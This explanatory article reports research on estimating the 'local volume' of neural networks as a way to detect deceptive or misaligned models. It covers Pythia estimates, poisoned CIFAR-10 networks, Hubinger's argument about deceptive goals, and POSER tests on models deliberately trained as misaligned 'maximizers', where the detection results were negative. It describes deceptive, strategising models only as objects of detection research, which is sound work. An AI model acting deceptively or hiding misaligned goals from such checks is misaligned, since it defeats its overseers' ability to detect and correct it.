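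For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits per weight that are enough to store the weights exactly. The excess must come from volume that the method missed, trained weights that are improbable under the starting distribution, or both. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

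### Training, overfitting and the cutoff

The local volume of Pythia 31M dropped quickly at the start of training and then shrank smoothly. This agrees with the quantisation results on other Pythia models, where later checkpoints were harder to compress.

In their test of overfitting, Scherlis and Belrose trained an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, with and without poisoning. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the conflicting objective slowed its learning. At around 30,000 steps, its volume fell below that of the normal network as its performance on new images became much worse. The difference also appeared when they measured volume only on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. A measurement that can tell two networks apart on such data would be valuable for detecting deception.

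A poisoned network has to learn wrong answers on top of right ones, so it should need more bits. But Hubinger argues that a deceptive model needs fewer bits than an aligned one. If that is right, the deceptive model should have the larger volume, and a search for unusually small volumes would miss it.

The way the estimates changed with the cutoff also casts doubt on what they measure. For small cutoffs, the volume was proportional to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, as if every weight mattered. In singular learning theory, this corresponds to the maximum learning coefficient, which is about 15 million for Pythia 31M, but Urdshals and colleagues obtained values in the hundreds for Pythia models. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this happened either because they used KL divergence instead of the loss, or because the Gaussian distribution limits how far flat directions can extend.

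The sampling method could also produce this pattern. Nearly every random direction has a component along a curved axis, so the distance to the edge grows as the square root of the cutoff. Raising that distance to the power n gives an exponent of n/2, regardless of how many flat axes the region has. If this is the reason, the method misses the flat directions, which distinguish simple solutions from complicated ones in singular learning theory.

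Current volume estimates are far too imprecise to compare goals. A gap of 10 to 10,000 bits between deceptive and intended models corresponds to 3 to 3,000 orders of magnitude in volume, but single samples from the estimator differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. Even a perfect estimate would cover only one region, while arguments about deception concern the total share of all the regions that lead to each kind of behaviour.

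### Misaligned models under random noise

EleutherAI tested whether local volume could at least be used to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. The researchers expected a model that strategises in depth to be more sensitive to small changes in its weights, and so to have a smaller volume. They used POSER, a benchmark of language models deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. The aligned models included a "truth-teller" and a "genie", and the misaligned ones were "maximizers".

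The baseline, the most successful method from the original POSER study, adds random noise to a model's activations instead of its weights. EleutherAI added noise of increasing strength at layer 15 and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Strong noise changed the misaligned models' outputs more than the aligned models' outputs, as in the original study. To measure local volume, EleutherAI used 25 random directions in weight space and scaled each one until the outputs had changed by a set amount.

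With noise in the weights, the misaligned models instead changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and the measure separated the two groups poorly whether one took a larger or a smaller change as the sign of misalignment. EleutherAI then measured both kinds of noise by the same KL divergence and restricted the weight noise to layer 15, but the two methods still gave different results.

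They also tried using local volume to detect individual inputs on which a model behaves anomalously. The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small local volume counts as anomalous | 0.380 | 8 |
| Unusual pattern of distances across fixed random directions | 0.572 | 10 |
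| Unusual internal activity (best method) | 0.762 | 10 |

A score of 0.380 means that anomalous inputs tended to have larger local volumes than normal ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. After these results, and earlier negative ones on the biases of different architectures, EleutherAI stopped planning further work on local volume and turned to studying the effects of changing the training data.

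The POSER result is good evidence against this estimator as a practical detector, at least for models of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about whether training favours deceptive goals. The volume around the misaligned models was slightly larger, as Hubinger's argument would predict, but the effect was weak and the estimator may have missed most of the volume. More importantly, POSER fine-tuned its models to have goals chosen in advance. The volume around such a model reflects how fine-tuning changed an existing network, and doesn't show how often ordinary training would have reached the same goal.
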